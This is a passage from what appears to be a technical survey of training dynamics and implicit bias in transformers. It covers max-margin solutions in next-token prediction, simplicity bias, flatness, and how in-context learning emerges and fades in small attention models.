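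The analysis begins with one step of gradient descent on everything except v. At the start, the random embeddings have almost no correlation with p, so attention is nearly uniform. Each occurrence of a token in a positive text moves its embedding slightly along v, and each occurrence in a negative text moves it the opposite way. The total movement is proportional to the token's signed frequency, which is its occurrences in positive texts minus its occurrences in negative texts, divided by the number of tokens in the dataset. In 100 reviews of 10 tokens each, a word with 30 occurrences in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones has a signed frequency of 0.02. A word that occurs equally often in both has a signed frequency of zero, and its embedding barely moves along v.

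Wu and colleagues then freeze the embeddings and train p by gradient flow. They assume that each text contains exactly one token that occurs only with its label, and that all other tokens have a signed frequency of zero. The norm of p then grows without bound. If its direction converges, p selects the label-bearing token in every text, and its direction is the max-margin direction for the tokens it selects. It may also select some, but never all, of the irrelevant tokens, and under a further condition it selects none of them. Unlike the earlier local result by Tarzanagh and colleagues, this one doesn't require p to start near the solution, because the embeddings already contain the necessary information after the first step.

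The theorem's conditions are far from practice. The first step size must be at least 4n²T², for n texts of T tokens, and the embedding dimension must exceed roughly the sixteenth power of that step size. Even two texts of two tokens would need more than 10⁴⁴ dimensions. Such large numbers often come from loose estimates in a proof, and the experiments suggest that the pattern doesn't depend on them. Wu and colleagues trained every parameter of a two-layer attention model on film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. Words more typical of positive or negative reviews ended with embeddings further along v in the corresponding direction and received higher attention scores. The match is qualitative, since real reviews contain many informative words and the theorem assumes one per text.

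## Predicting the next token in text

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token. The model reads the text so far, known as the context, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The same context can have different continuations. For example, "she works as a" may continue with "doctor" in one document and "lawyer" in another. No model can give both tokens a probability near 1, so training can't drive the loss towards zero as it can in the classification tasks above.

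Suppose token A follows a certain context 75% of the time, B 25% of the time, and C never. A model that outputs exactly these frequencies has an average loss of 0.75 × ln(1/0.75) + 0.25 × ln(1/0.25) = 0.562 nats, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. This is the entropy of the data, and no other prediction gives a lower average loss.

The model gives each token a score, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the average loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the observed frequency. A's logit therefore stops moving when its probability reaches 0.75, and B's when its probability reaches 0.25. The gap between the two logits is then ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If the gap grew to 3, the model would overestimate A's probability and the loss would rise to at least 0.799. C's observed frequency is zero,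 but softmax always gives it a positive probability, so every update lowers its logit a little further.

The table follows the three logits when training adjusts them directly by gradient flow, starting from zero.

| Time | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.099 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.887 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 3.6 | 0.569 |
| 10,000 | 1.10 | 8.2 | 0.5624 |

A's lead over B settles early, while B's lead over C keeps growing like log t.

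### A finite part and a growing part

A real model can't adjust each logit separately, because all contexts share the same weights. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) studies the simplest model with shared weights. The model represents each context as a fixed vector h of d numbers, and training changes only the matrix W that turns h into the logits Wh.

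The loss can approach the entropy of the data if two matrices exist. The first reproduces the frequencies by giving any two tokens that follow the same context logits that differ by the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. The second separates seen tokens from unseen ones. In every context, it gives all the tokens that follow equal logits, at least 1 higher than the logit of any token that never follows. Adding ever larger multiples of the second matrix to the first drives the unseen tokens' probabilities towards zero without changing the proportions among the seen ones. Both matrices exist whenever the context vectors are linearly independent and d exceeds the number of distinct contexts.

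In that case infinitely many separating matrices exist, and the training loss doesn't determine which one the weights follow. Thrampoulidis proves that, from any starting point, gradient descent with a small enough constant step leads the weights toward the direction of the one with the smallest Frobenius norm. This is a max-margin solution, with the margin between seen and unseen tokens. W grows without limit in this solution's direction, while the part of W that sets the proportions among seen tokens converges to a finite matrix.

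In the example with one context and a context vector of length 1, the finite part of the logits is 0.549 for A, −0.549 for B and 0 for C. The growing part is 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and −2/3 for C, multiplied by a number that increases throughout training. The frequencies affect only the finite part. In the growing part, a token that follows a context once in a thousand times counts as seen, just like one that follows it nearly every time.

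The choice of separating matrix matters for contexts that weren't in the training set. If we add a second context that C always follows, with a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the first context's vector, the growing part gives A, B and C logits of −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3 in the second context. For a new context whose vector lies halfway between these two vectors, the growing parts cancel, so all three tokens keep a positive probability. A separating matrix with twice the margin in the second context would approach the same training loss, but it would eventually give C all the probability in the new context.

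The theorem assumes fixed context vectors, but a language model learns its context representations along with its other parameters. The condition on d is also unrealistic, because a large text corpus has many more distinct contexts than a model has dimensions. Context length may matter too. *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training* (Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi, 2026) shows that in linear models that apply the same weights repeatedly, the shorter examples can determine the max-margin limit, although these models are trained on a final label rather than on every next token.

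### The token-priority graph

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* that attention weights split into the same two parts in a single attention layer where only W, the merged query-key matrix, is trained. The layer outputs the attention-weighted average of its input tokens, and a fixed output layer matches each token only with itself. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the total attention on copies of the correct next token. Li and colleagues assume that this token already appears in the input, so the model only learns which token to copy.

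Token-priority graphs summarise the training data, with one graph for each possible last token. Each training sequence with that last token adds arrows from the correct next token to every other token in the sequence. An arrow from A to B means that A was the correct next token in at least one sequence that also contained B.

Suppose the training data contain two sequences that end in D:

- "A B D" continues with A three times out of four and with B once, which gives arrows from A to B and D, and from B to A and D.
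- "A C D" always continues with A, which gives arrows from A to C and D.

The arrows lead from A to B and back, so A and B form a strongly connected component, a group in which a path of arrows leads from every token to every other. C and D are each a separate component because arrows lead to them but none lead back.

Li and colleagues show that W grows in the direction of the smallest matrix that satisfies two sets of constraints. Tokens in the same component must have equal attention scores. If an arrow leads from one component to another, the token at its start must score at least 1 higher than the token at its end. The second set resembles the constraints of the attention SVM, except that the graph determines which tokens must score higher, instead of a fixed optimal token.

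The split arises because the loss limits the gap between A and B but not their lead over C and D. On "A B D", the loss is lowest when A gets 75% of the attention and B gets 25%, which again requires a gap of ln 3 between their scores. If that gap grew without limit, B's attention would go to zero and the loss would become infinite, because B is sometimes the correct answer. Attention on C or D only raises the loss, so A's and B's lead over them has to keep growing. Li and colleagues call the growing part hard retrieval, since it picks out the highest component present in the sequence, and the finite part soft composition, since it sets the proportions within that component.

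The sequence "B C D" isn't in the training data. When given it, the model attends to B, even though no training sequence contained both B and C, because B ranks equally with A and A ranks above C. The data alone determine this result, since it holds for every W that approaches the lowest loss. They don't determine the order of C and D, because neither was ever the correct answer. If the token vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, the smallest W ranks C and D equally.

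This solution has the same two-part form as the one proposed for heads that select several tokens, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. The assumptions about the output layer and the logarithmic loss make the problem convex, so training can't get stuck on a locally optimal token, which can happen in ordinary token selection. Li and colleagues find that without these assumptions, training can settle on a local direction.

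### Simple statistics come first

These theorems describe the limit a model approaches if training continues forever. Real training stops well before that limit, so the order in which the model learns patterns also affects its final solution.

Researchers can study that order by testing a model on artificial text that contains only simple patterns. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, counted how often each token and each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in the Pile, a large text collection. From these counts they randomly generated unigram text, in which each token appears at its usual frequency regardless of its neighbours, and bigram text, in which each token depends only on the one before it. They then measured the loss on both kinds of text at checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion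 parameters trained on the Pile.

A model that has learned only token frequencies predicts unigram text as well as possible. Its loss on that text should rise once it also learns which tokens tend to follow which, because unigram text lacks those patterns. Belrose and colleagues observed this, and found that the loss on unigram text reached its early low before the loss on bigram text did. Both lows came between about 64 and 256 training steps, and both losses then rose until about step 1,000. The curves hardly changed across random seeds.

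The losses then fell again, which the simple account doesn't predict. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from the text in the prompt. After step 8,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's loss on bigram text began to fall over the course of a sequence, as expected if the model infers the statistics from the earlier text. The smallest models later got worse again on the random text. The researchers suggest that small models lose the simple statistics when they learn more complex ones, but they didn't test this directly.

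Counting runs of tokens soon becomes infeasible as the runs get longer, because most long runs occur only once or never. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) therefore classifies patterns by how many tokens interact, regardless of where those tokens are in the sentence. In an interaction of order two, one token affects the prediction of another. In an interaction of order three, two tokens have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects, as when "not" reverses the meaning of "good".

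To isolate these interactions, Rende and colleagues built simplified copies, or clones, of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained attention models whose weights depend on position but not content, and which square the numbers passed between layers. Squaring multiplies the contributions of different tokens, so a model with n layers can capture interactions only up to order 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, which is two for one layer, three for two and five for three. Text sampled from such a model contains no interactions above its limit.

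They then trained an ordinary transformer with four attention blocks on the real articles to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides (masked language modelling), and tested it on the clones. For about the first 20 passes through the data, its losses on the different clones stayed close. After about 60 passes, the loss stopped falling on clones with only low-order interactions but kept falling on clones with higher-order interactions. Rende and colleagues report the same sequence for TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and for models trained on next-token prediction.

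In a controlled experiment, a three-layer version of the special model was trained on generated sequences of 20 tokens whose true interactions were of order four. The loss paused at the level of the best possible order-two model, then at that of the best order-three model, and finally reached that of the true distribution. The last layer's weights changed first, then the middle layer's, then the first layer's.

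The gradients explain why the layers learn in this order. A residual connection lets the last layer act directly on the input tokens, so it can learn pairwise effects on its own. An earlier layer affects the output only through the layers after it, and the squaring adds a further factor of the earlier layer's own weights to its gradient. When all weights are small, this gradient is a product of small numbers, so the earlier layer's weights hardly change until the later layers' weights have grown. This is a form of saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which training adds one component of the solution at a time.

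Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derive similar results for transformers that learn from natural text. Their model has several attention layers, position information and residual connections, but no feed-forward layers. They show that after s steps at learning rate η, each weight matrix is close to a statistic of the training text multiplied by a known factor:

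| Weights | Statistic they approximate | Leading factor |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | How often one token directly follows another | sη |
| Value matrices | The same, combined with which tokens appear anywhere earlier in the context | (sη)²/2 |
| Query-key matrices | A further combination, which also reflects which tokens are interchangeable | (sη)⁴/8 |

Two tokens are interchangeable in this sense if similar tokens come before them, as with "car" and "truck". Since sη is well below 1 early in training, its higher powers are much smaller. If sη is 0.01, for example, the factors are 0.01, 0.00005 and about 0.000000001. The output matrix therefore learns adjacent pairs long before attention learns anything substantial, which fits Pythia's early success on bigram text.

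For sequences of 1,024 tokens and eight layers, the theorem covers at most ten steps of full-batch gradient descent from very small initial weights. Im and colleagues report that the formulas closely matched the trained weights well beyond this early stage, and that the predicted associations correlate with the behaviour of an existing language model.

### The order in which skills appear

Language models learn skills such as translation and arithmetic as well as token statistics. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that models acquire skills in a stable order, and that combined skills come after the skills they combine. They call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis.

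They tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints each over the first trillion training tokens. Of the 91 test tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form, and 38 chained simple ones together, such as producing the "-ing" form in capitals. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeded 80%.

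The order was similar across models. Copying came first, followed by changes of letter case, changes of word form, and translation. Over all 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation (1 means an identical order) ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, even though they had trained on very different mixtures of ordinary text and code.

The evidence that models learn combined skills after the component skills is weaker. Of 76 comparisons, 54 fitted the hypothesis. In 19, the model learned the combined task before one of its parts, and in 3, before both. Those 3 all involved a task that asks for the first letter of a word. Producing a familiar combination may be easier for a model than isolating one step of it, so the way researchers divide up a task need not match how a model performs it.

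The similarity between models also depends on how the researchers define learning. When a task counted as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best accuracy, the correlations dropped substantially. Liu, Sun and colleagues argue that this measure is misleading because a weak model can reach that fraction of its poor final score very early. The objection is reasonable, but the 80% threshold is also flawed, because tasks that a model never learns all tie for last place. Tasks too hard for most of the models therefore raise the correlation without providing any information about the order of learning.

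Liu, Sun and colleagues also estimated a combined task's learning curve from the curves of other tasks that produce similar internal activity in the model. Averaged over tasks, the estimates explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. The method uses only prompts that the model answers correctly, so it can reconstruct how a skill developed but can't forecast one the model doesn't yet have.

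These models may learn patterns in the same order because of their training data rather than an implicit bias. They all train on human text, in which some patterns are both more common and more useful for prediction, and any good learner might pick those up first. The controlled experiments of Rende and colleagues and the calculations of Im and colleagues are better evidence that the architecture and gradient descent contribute to the order.

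### Equal loss, different usefulness

Two language models can also make the same predictions but have different internal representations. This matters when developers adapt a model to another task, because the adapted model builds on those representations. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie et al., 2022) tested whether training tends to reach some representations over others when the loss is equal.

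The researchers needed text whose entropy they could calculate, so they could tell when a model had reached the lowest possible loss. They generated it from random grammars, hidden Markov models (where a chain of unobserved states produces the tokens) and OPT, an existing language model. They trained networks of 2 to 730 million parameters to predict hidden tokens in this text, then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its internal vectors for a second task, such as identifying the grammatical category of part of a sentence.

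Accuracy on the second task kept rising after the loss stopped falling. Larger models were also more accurate than smaller ones at nearly the same loss, by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden Markov text and 2.0 on the OPT text.

In the most direct comparison, Liu, Xie and colleagues trained two transformers of the same size and architecture, one normally and one with an extra objective that made its representations less useful for the second task. They also evaluated a hypothetical model, a lookup table whose internal vectors are the correct probabilities.

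| Model | Loss (minimum 3.196) | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a perfect loss but the least useful representations. A large enough transformer could implement it, but normal training doesn't reach it. Good predictions alone therefore can't explain why the normally trained model's representations are useful.

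### Flatness as an explanation

Liu, Xie and colleagues propose that training tends to reach flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. A smaller trace means a flatter solution.

The proposed mechanism depends on the entropy floor. When a classifier fits every label with near certainty, the gradient on each example almost vanishes and SGD nearly stops. In language modelling, the average gradient is zero at the minimum but the gradient on a single example isn't. In the example with A and B, the gradient for A's logit is −0.25 when A comes next and +0.75 when B does. The average is zero and the variance is 0.1875, which is also the curvature of the loss in that logit (0.75 × 0.25). Gradient noise and curvature are equal in this way whenever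 a model's predictions match the true probabilities.

The noise keeps moving the weights around the set of minima. This set is like the level floor of a valley whose walls are steep at one end and gentle at the other. Each time noise pushes the weights up a wall, the downhill direction points partly back to the floor and partly towards the gentler end, so over many steps the weights drift towards flatter minima. Liu, Xie and colleagues state a theorem to this effect for SGD with a very small learning rate, starting from a minimum. The drift is slow, and halving the learning rate quadruples the number of steps it takes.

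The measurements fit this account. After the loss converged, the trace fell while accuracy on the second task rose. On another grammar task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the model trained with the harmful objective. As models trained on the grammar text got larger, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. But these are correlations, and the theorem doesn't cover AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay used to train the models.

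For an artificial language whose sentences have equal numbers of left and right brackets, they also prove that the flattest solution is the useful one. When one bracket is hidden, a one-layer transformer can find it by counting how many more there are of one kind than the other, or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answer. The counting solution is flatter, and its representation also works for measuring the imbalance in strings with unequal numbers of left and right brackets.

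Thrampoulidis argues that the proof of the general theorem relies on an earlier result about regression with single-number labels, which doesn't apply to the cross-entropy loss of language models. He also points out that the theorem doesn't cover text in which some tokens never follow some contexts. In that case no finite weights reach the minimum, as with token C, so training can't start from a minimum and drift along it. These objections don't affect the experimental results.

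Flatness also depends on which weights a network uses to compute a function. Suppose a model multiplies its input by u and then by v, and fits the data whenever uv = 1. If the loss is half the squared error on an input of 1, the trace of its Hessian at these solutions is u² + v², which is 2 when both weights are 1 and about 100 when they are 10 and 0.1. Both versions give the same outputs, and a linear classifier could use their internal values equally well. A small trace therefore can't be what makes a representation useful in general, even if the two are correlated among models trained in similar ways.

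Liu, Xie and colleagues used simplified text because models trained on real text at scale were still too far from the entropy floor for an exact comparison. Liu, Sun and colleagues cite three papers from 2025 and 2026 for the broader point that total loss doesn't directly track performance on later tasks, but they don't test whether flatness explains the mismatch.

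## Inferring a rule from examples in the prompt

In-context learning lets a trained transformer infer a rule from a few examples in its prompt and apply it to a new input without changing its weights. Researchers study this largely through linear regression. Each prompt contains N pairs (x, y), where x is a vector of D numbers and y = wᵀx, followed by a query x_q whose y is missing. Each prompt has its own vector w, which stays the same throughout that prompt.

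Several procedures could predict the missing y. Least squares uses every direction of the input, while principal component regression uses only the few directions in which the inputs vary most. If the training prompts reuse a limited set of w's, a model can also memorise the set and use the pairs only to recognise which w applies. This works on the training prompts but fails on a prompt with a new w.

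### How a head uses the examples

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, study a single attention layer without the softmax, trained on squared error with a fresh random w for every prompt. In its simplest version, head i has a key vector kᵢ, a query vector qᵢ and a single number vᵢ, its value weight. The head gives example n the score (kᵢᵀxₙ)(qᵢᵀx_q), multiplies that example's y by the score, and averages over the examples. Summed over the heads, this gives

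prediction = Σᵢ vᵢ · (cᵀkᵢ) · (qᵢᵀx_q), where c = (1/N) Σₙ yₙxₙ

The vector c measures how y varies with each input coordinate. Each head projects c onto one direction, projects the query onto one direction, and multiplies the two resulting numbers.

Suppose the inputs have two independent coordinates with variances 1 and 0.5, and w = (2, −1). In a long prompt, c is close to (2, −0.5), which is w with each coordinate multiplied by the variance of the corresponding input coordinate. A head whose vectors lie along the first axis, with weights that multiply to 1, contributes 2 times the query's first coordinate. A head along the second axis needs weights that multiply to 2 to cancel the factor of 0.5, and it then contributes −1 times the second coordinate. For the query (1, 3), the two heads together give the correct answer, 2 − 3 = −1, while the first head alone gives 2.

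The trained model only approximates least squares, because it uses the average spread of inputs over all training prompts, stored in its weights, rather than the spread in the given prompt. If the example inputs in a new prompt were twice as long as usual, c and the prediction would both be four times as large.

### Why the strongest direction comes first

The saddle-to-saddle dynamics that Rende and colleagues found across layers also occur across heads. A head's contribution is a product of three factors, so while all three are close to zero, they barely change. The model is then near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but moving in some directions would still lower the loss.

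Zhang and colleagues reduce what happens next to one equation per head. When a head's key and query vectors line up with an input direction of variance λ, its three factors share a common size v. For long prompts, and in suitable units of time,

rate of change of v = λ²v² − λ³v⁵

The variance is squared in the first term because it enters once through c and once through the query. The second term stops the growth when v³ = 1/λ, the multiplier that undoes the variance. While v is small, only the first term matters, and v rises sharply at around time 1/(λ²v₀), where v₀ is its starting size. With v₀ = 0.01, this happens at around time 100 for a variance of 1 and time 400 for a variance of 0.5.

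The table solves the full equation for two heads that already point along these two directions.

| Time | Value weight, strong direction | Value weight, weak direction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 1.50 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.013 | 1.50 |
| 110 | 1.00 | 0.014 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.040 | 0.50 |
| 390 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 410 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.00 |

Both heads start at the same size, but the weaker one grows a quarter as fast. Because growth speeds up with size, the weaker head is still tiny when the stronger one finishes growing. The loss falls in two sudden drops with a long plateau between them. A model stopped at time 300 performs principal component regression with one component, so it outputs 2 for the query (1, 3).

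Zhang and colleagues prove that, with D input directions, there are 2ᴰ different functions at which training could stop, one for every subset of the directions. From small initial weights, training reaches only D + 1 of them, adding directions in order of variance. They support this order with simulations and an approximate derivation, not a full proof. In simulations with four directions and 31 examples per prompt, the loss plateaued at the predicted levels in all six runs, and at each drop one more head aligned with the next direction.

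Larger initial weights shorten the plateaus. At the largest scale tested, the loss fell smoothly with no steps, and Zhang and colleagues note that practical initialisations often lie between these extremes. The form of the initial weights also matters. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses a linear-attention model whose key and query matrices both start as a small multiple of the identity matrix. Gradient flow then learns only how much to scale each input direction, without having to find the directions.

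The steps also depend on how many key-query pairs a head has. In practice a head has many, and they share its value weights. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, a head with R pairs has one value weight. Once that weight has grown, the gradients on all R pairs are larger, and the head learns its remaining pairs quickly. With eight directions and two pairs per head, the loss had clear plateaus after the model had learned zero, two, four and six directions, and short plateaus or none in between. The optimiser also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that a simplified Muon learns all the heads at once on this task.

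### Merged and separate matrices

If each head trains a single matrix U in place of separate keys and queries, the loss no longer falls in several steps. Zhang and colleagues find a single plateau followed by one abrupt drop. The gradient on U is the head's value weight times a matrix that initially contains every input direction. Learning a direction therefore doesn't require its own weights to grow first, and all directions improve together once the value weight is large. The plateau's length depends only on the logarithm of the weights' initial size, whereas the plateaus with separate matrices lengthen in inverse proportion to that size.

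Both versions end at the same function because, with unlimited training prompts, only one predictor in this model minimises the squared error. The parameterisation therefore affects only what the model can do during training. Zhang and colleagues added softmax to both versions and again saw the loss drop once with merged matrices and several times with separate rank-one matrices, although the loss was less flat between drops.

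With few training prompts, a merged matrix and separately trained matrices can reach different final solutions. A merged matrix has about D² entries, so with fewer than D² prompts, many matrices fit equally well. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) reports that the separately trained matrices then had lower error on new prompts. With more data, both versions reached a similar diagonal matrix, which is the optimal solution. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, derive exact training dynamics for a one-head linear model with a finite training set, and connect the onset of memorisation and generalisation to the curvature of the loss.

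Merging the matrices can sometimes slow training. Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, study attention matrices whose rank grows with the token dimension d, trained by SGD on a fresh sample at each step. Training the merged matrix directly can leave it no better than chance after about d² log d samples. Writing it as WWᵀ, with the same matrix for keys and queries, breaks the symmetry that causes the stall, and training begins to recover the target within that number of samples. With two different matrices, the result depends on whether a fast early phase of training happens to break the symmetry. Theoretical work tends to merge the matrices, which can therefore hide a difficulty in training as well as a sequence of steps.

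### Gradual rank increase in larger models

Each step in the linear model adds one direction, so the rank of what the attention layer has learned rises by one. In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) had already proved a similar result for a transformer with softmax and any number of layers, under the strong restriction that every attention matrix is diagonal. The product of the key and query matrices is then also diagonal, and each diagonal entry is a product uv of two single weights. The same is true of the product of the value and output matrices.

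If g is the downhill slope of the loss with respect to uv, gradient flow changes u at the rate gv and v at the rate gu, so both grow exponentially at rate g. Suppose u and v start at 10⁻⁶ in each of two coordinates, with g = 1 in the first and g = 0.5 in the second. In the first coordinate, u and v reach 1 at time 13.8. By then, those in the second have reached only 10⁻³, so their product is about 10⁻⁶ and still has no visible effect. Once the first coordinate settles, the model makes different errors, which changes the slopes, and another coordinate grows. At each stage, the rank of one of the two products in one head rises by at most one.

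The proof assumes gradient flow from very small initial weights, smooth activation functions, and training of the attention weights only. It also assumes that no two coordinates become active at the same moment and that each stage ends at a stable point with finite weights. That last condition rules out losses under which the weights grow forever, as in logistic regression on separable data.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues then dropped these restrictions and trained transformers to classify images from CIFAR and ImageNet, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They used Adam, cross-entropy loss and full matrices, and trained every layer. Because standard initial weights are large and have high rank, they subtracted the initial key-query product from the current one and measured the stable rank of the difference. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, and it gives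 a smoothed count of the directions that matter. The stable rank of the difference rose gradually during training but stayed low compared with that of the initial weights. In an image model, smaller initial weights led to lower final ranks.

These experiments show a trend but not the separate stages described in the theorem. The difference between the current and initial weights starts as a zero matrix, so some growth in its rank is unsurprising. It is more informative that the rank stayed low. The trained weights need not have low rank, since they still include the random initial weights.

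*Focus and Dilution* (2026) supports the idea that training proceeds in stages, but suggests that attention may not take part in the earliest one. In its model, the key and query matrices stay near their small initial size while two other weight matrices quickly approach a rank-one form. When all weights are zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention scores is also zero, so the rest of the network has to move away from zero before attention can learn.

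### Whether the architecture itself favours low rank

A bias towards low rank could come from the path of training or from the set of functions the architecture can express. In *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?*, Ribot, Alexandr and Seigal (2026) examine the second possibility for attention without the softmax, also called lightning attention. They fix a target function that the model cannot express and look for the closest functions that it can. If these have lower rank than the model allows, and still do when the target changes slightly, the architecture alone favours low rank.

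The model is usually not biased toward a lower rank. Ribot and colleagues prove this for prompts of several tokens and attention matrices of rank two or more. The reason is similar to why the best approximation of rank at most two to a rank-three matrix has rank exactly two, because using the second direction always reduces the error.

An exception arises for several tokens when the attention matrix has rank one and the output for each token is a single number. The model then depends on its value vector v and key vector k only through the symmetric matrix ½(vkᵀ + kvᵀ), which can have at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. If the target needs two positive eigenvalues, the model's closest fit may set the second to zero. The symmetric matrix then has rank one, and v and k lie along the same line.

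Ribot and colleagues tested this case with targets whose eigenvalues were 1 and 0.2. They started the model at 1 and −0.05 and trained it for 500 steps with Adam. Over 30 runs, the ratio of the symmetric matrix's second singular value to its first fell rapidly to zero. The ratio fell more slowly when they added softmax. The softmax result is only suggestive, because the theorem doesn't cover softmax and the test was very small, with two tokens of two dimensions.

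Gradual rank increase in ordinary attention therefore probably has another cause. Ribot and colleagues point to the training dynamics or structure in the target. The results on small initial weights describe one such dynamic, and the bias toward low nuclear norm when keys and queries are trained separately is another.

### Recognising a known rule or working out a new one

When every prompt uses a new w, memorising particular w's doesn't help the model. Real training data contain a limited number of tasks, so a model may reduce its loss by storing them. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on regression prompts with a limited set of w's. Below a threshold number of w's, the models behaved as if only those w's were possible and failed on new ones. Above it, they came close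 to ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small coefficients, and handled new w's well.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) look inside the model on both sides of such a threshold. They use Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. They draw K random tables of transition probabilities between ten states and keep them fixed. Each training sequence comes from one of the K chains, and a two-layer transformer predicts the next state at every position.

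Four predictors are possible. A model can rely on the frequencies in the prompt alone, or it can use them to identify one of the K stored chains. In either case it can count single states or pairs of neighbouring states.

| | Counts single states | Counts pairs of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Generalises | Predicts each state about as often as it has occurred in the prompt | Predicts what has followed the current state earlier in the prompt |
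| Memorises | Uses state frequencies to recognise the chain, then applies its stored transitions | Uses pair frequencies to recognise the chain, then applies its stored transitions |

For example, the prompt could be "A B A B A", with two stored chains. One switches state 90% of the time, and the other moves to A or B with equal probability. If the counts aren't smoothed, the single-state generaliser gives B a probability of 40%, because two of the five states are B. The pair generaliser gives it 100%, because B followed A both times. Each chain visits A and B equally often, so the single-state memoriser weights the chains equally and averages their predictions, 90% and 50%, to get 70%. All four transitions in the prompt are switches, which makes the first chain about ten times as likely as the second, so the pair memoriser gives B 87%.

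The pair generaliser is best on new chains, but the pair memoriser achieves the lowest loss on the training chains, because recognising a chain takes fewer observations than estimating its whole table. The training loss therefore favours memorisation at any finite K, and something else must explain any lasting generalisation.

Gibson and colleagues compared the transformer's outputs with all four predictors throughout training, reproducing and extending a pattern from earlier work.

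| Number of chains K | Early in training | Next | With long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Single-state generaliser | Single-state memoriser | Gradual change to pair memoriser |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Single-state generaliser | Sudden change to pair generaliser | Pair memoriser |
| Above about 7,000 | Single-state generaliser | Sudden change to pair generaliser | Pair generaliser remains (extrapolated) |

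The thresholds apply to this small model and would change with its size and settings. Above the lower threshold, the time at which the pair generaliser appears doesn't depend on K.

The two pair predictors use different circuits. The generaliser uses the previous-token head and induction head that Gonon and colleagues saw in their copying task, but its induction head averages over all earlier matches. In the memoriser, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbours, and the second layer's attention averages these codes over the whole prompt. The resulting vector identifies the chain, and the last feed-forward network combines it with the current state. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this vector with one from a different chain's sequence, the model's predictions followed the other chain.

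### Why the change to pairs is sudden

The pair generaliser needs two attention heads. The earlier head attends to the previous state, which helps little unless the later head uses the result, and the later head has nothing to match until the earlier one works. On a rough calculation, the single-state solution is a saddle point from which training could move in either direction.

Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to a model with a few parameters and found that two weak regularities in the data move both heads toward the right solution. A random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it visited two steps earlier, which favours attention to the previous state. Single-state averages also contain a little information about which states tend to precede which, enough for the matching head to start learning. Both effects weaken as sequences get longer, so when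 the loss includes only the final prediction, the plateau should last for a time proportional to N/log N, where N is the sequence length.

Simulations agreed with this prediction, both in the reduced model and in a more standard transformer trained by SGD with momentum, a version of SGD that also uses past gradients. The researchers also resampled the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removes the first regularity. As the theory predicts, attention to the previous state then grew with the square of time instead of linearly. The theory does not fully describe what happens with other optimisers and ways of encoding position.

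### In-context learning that fades

Between the two thresholds, a model learns to handle new chains, then loses that ability as it memorises the training chains. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) described this kind of loss earlier in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, and Zhang and colleagues list six later papers that reproduce it in other settings.

In the Markov task, the fading is a form of overfitting, because the training loss keeps falling while the loss on new chains rises. The time between when the pair generaliser appears and the first sign of memorisation increases with K, roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)². By this formula, a model trained on 4,000 chains keeps generalising about four times as long as one trained on 1,000. Gibson and colleagues suggest that above 7,000 chains the network can't store and retrieve the tables reliably. They extrapolated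 to this figure, though the share of chains that models had memorised pointed to a similar value.

### Fit against complexity

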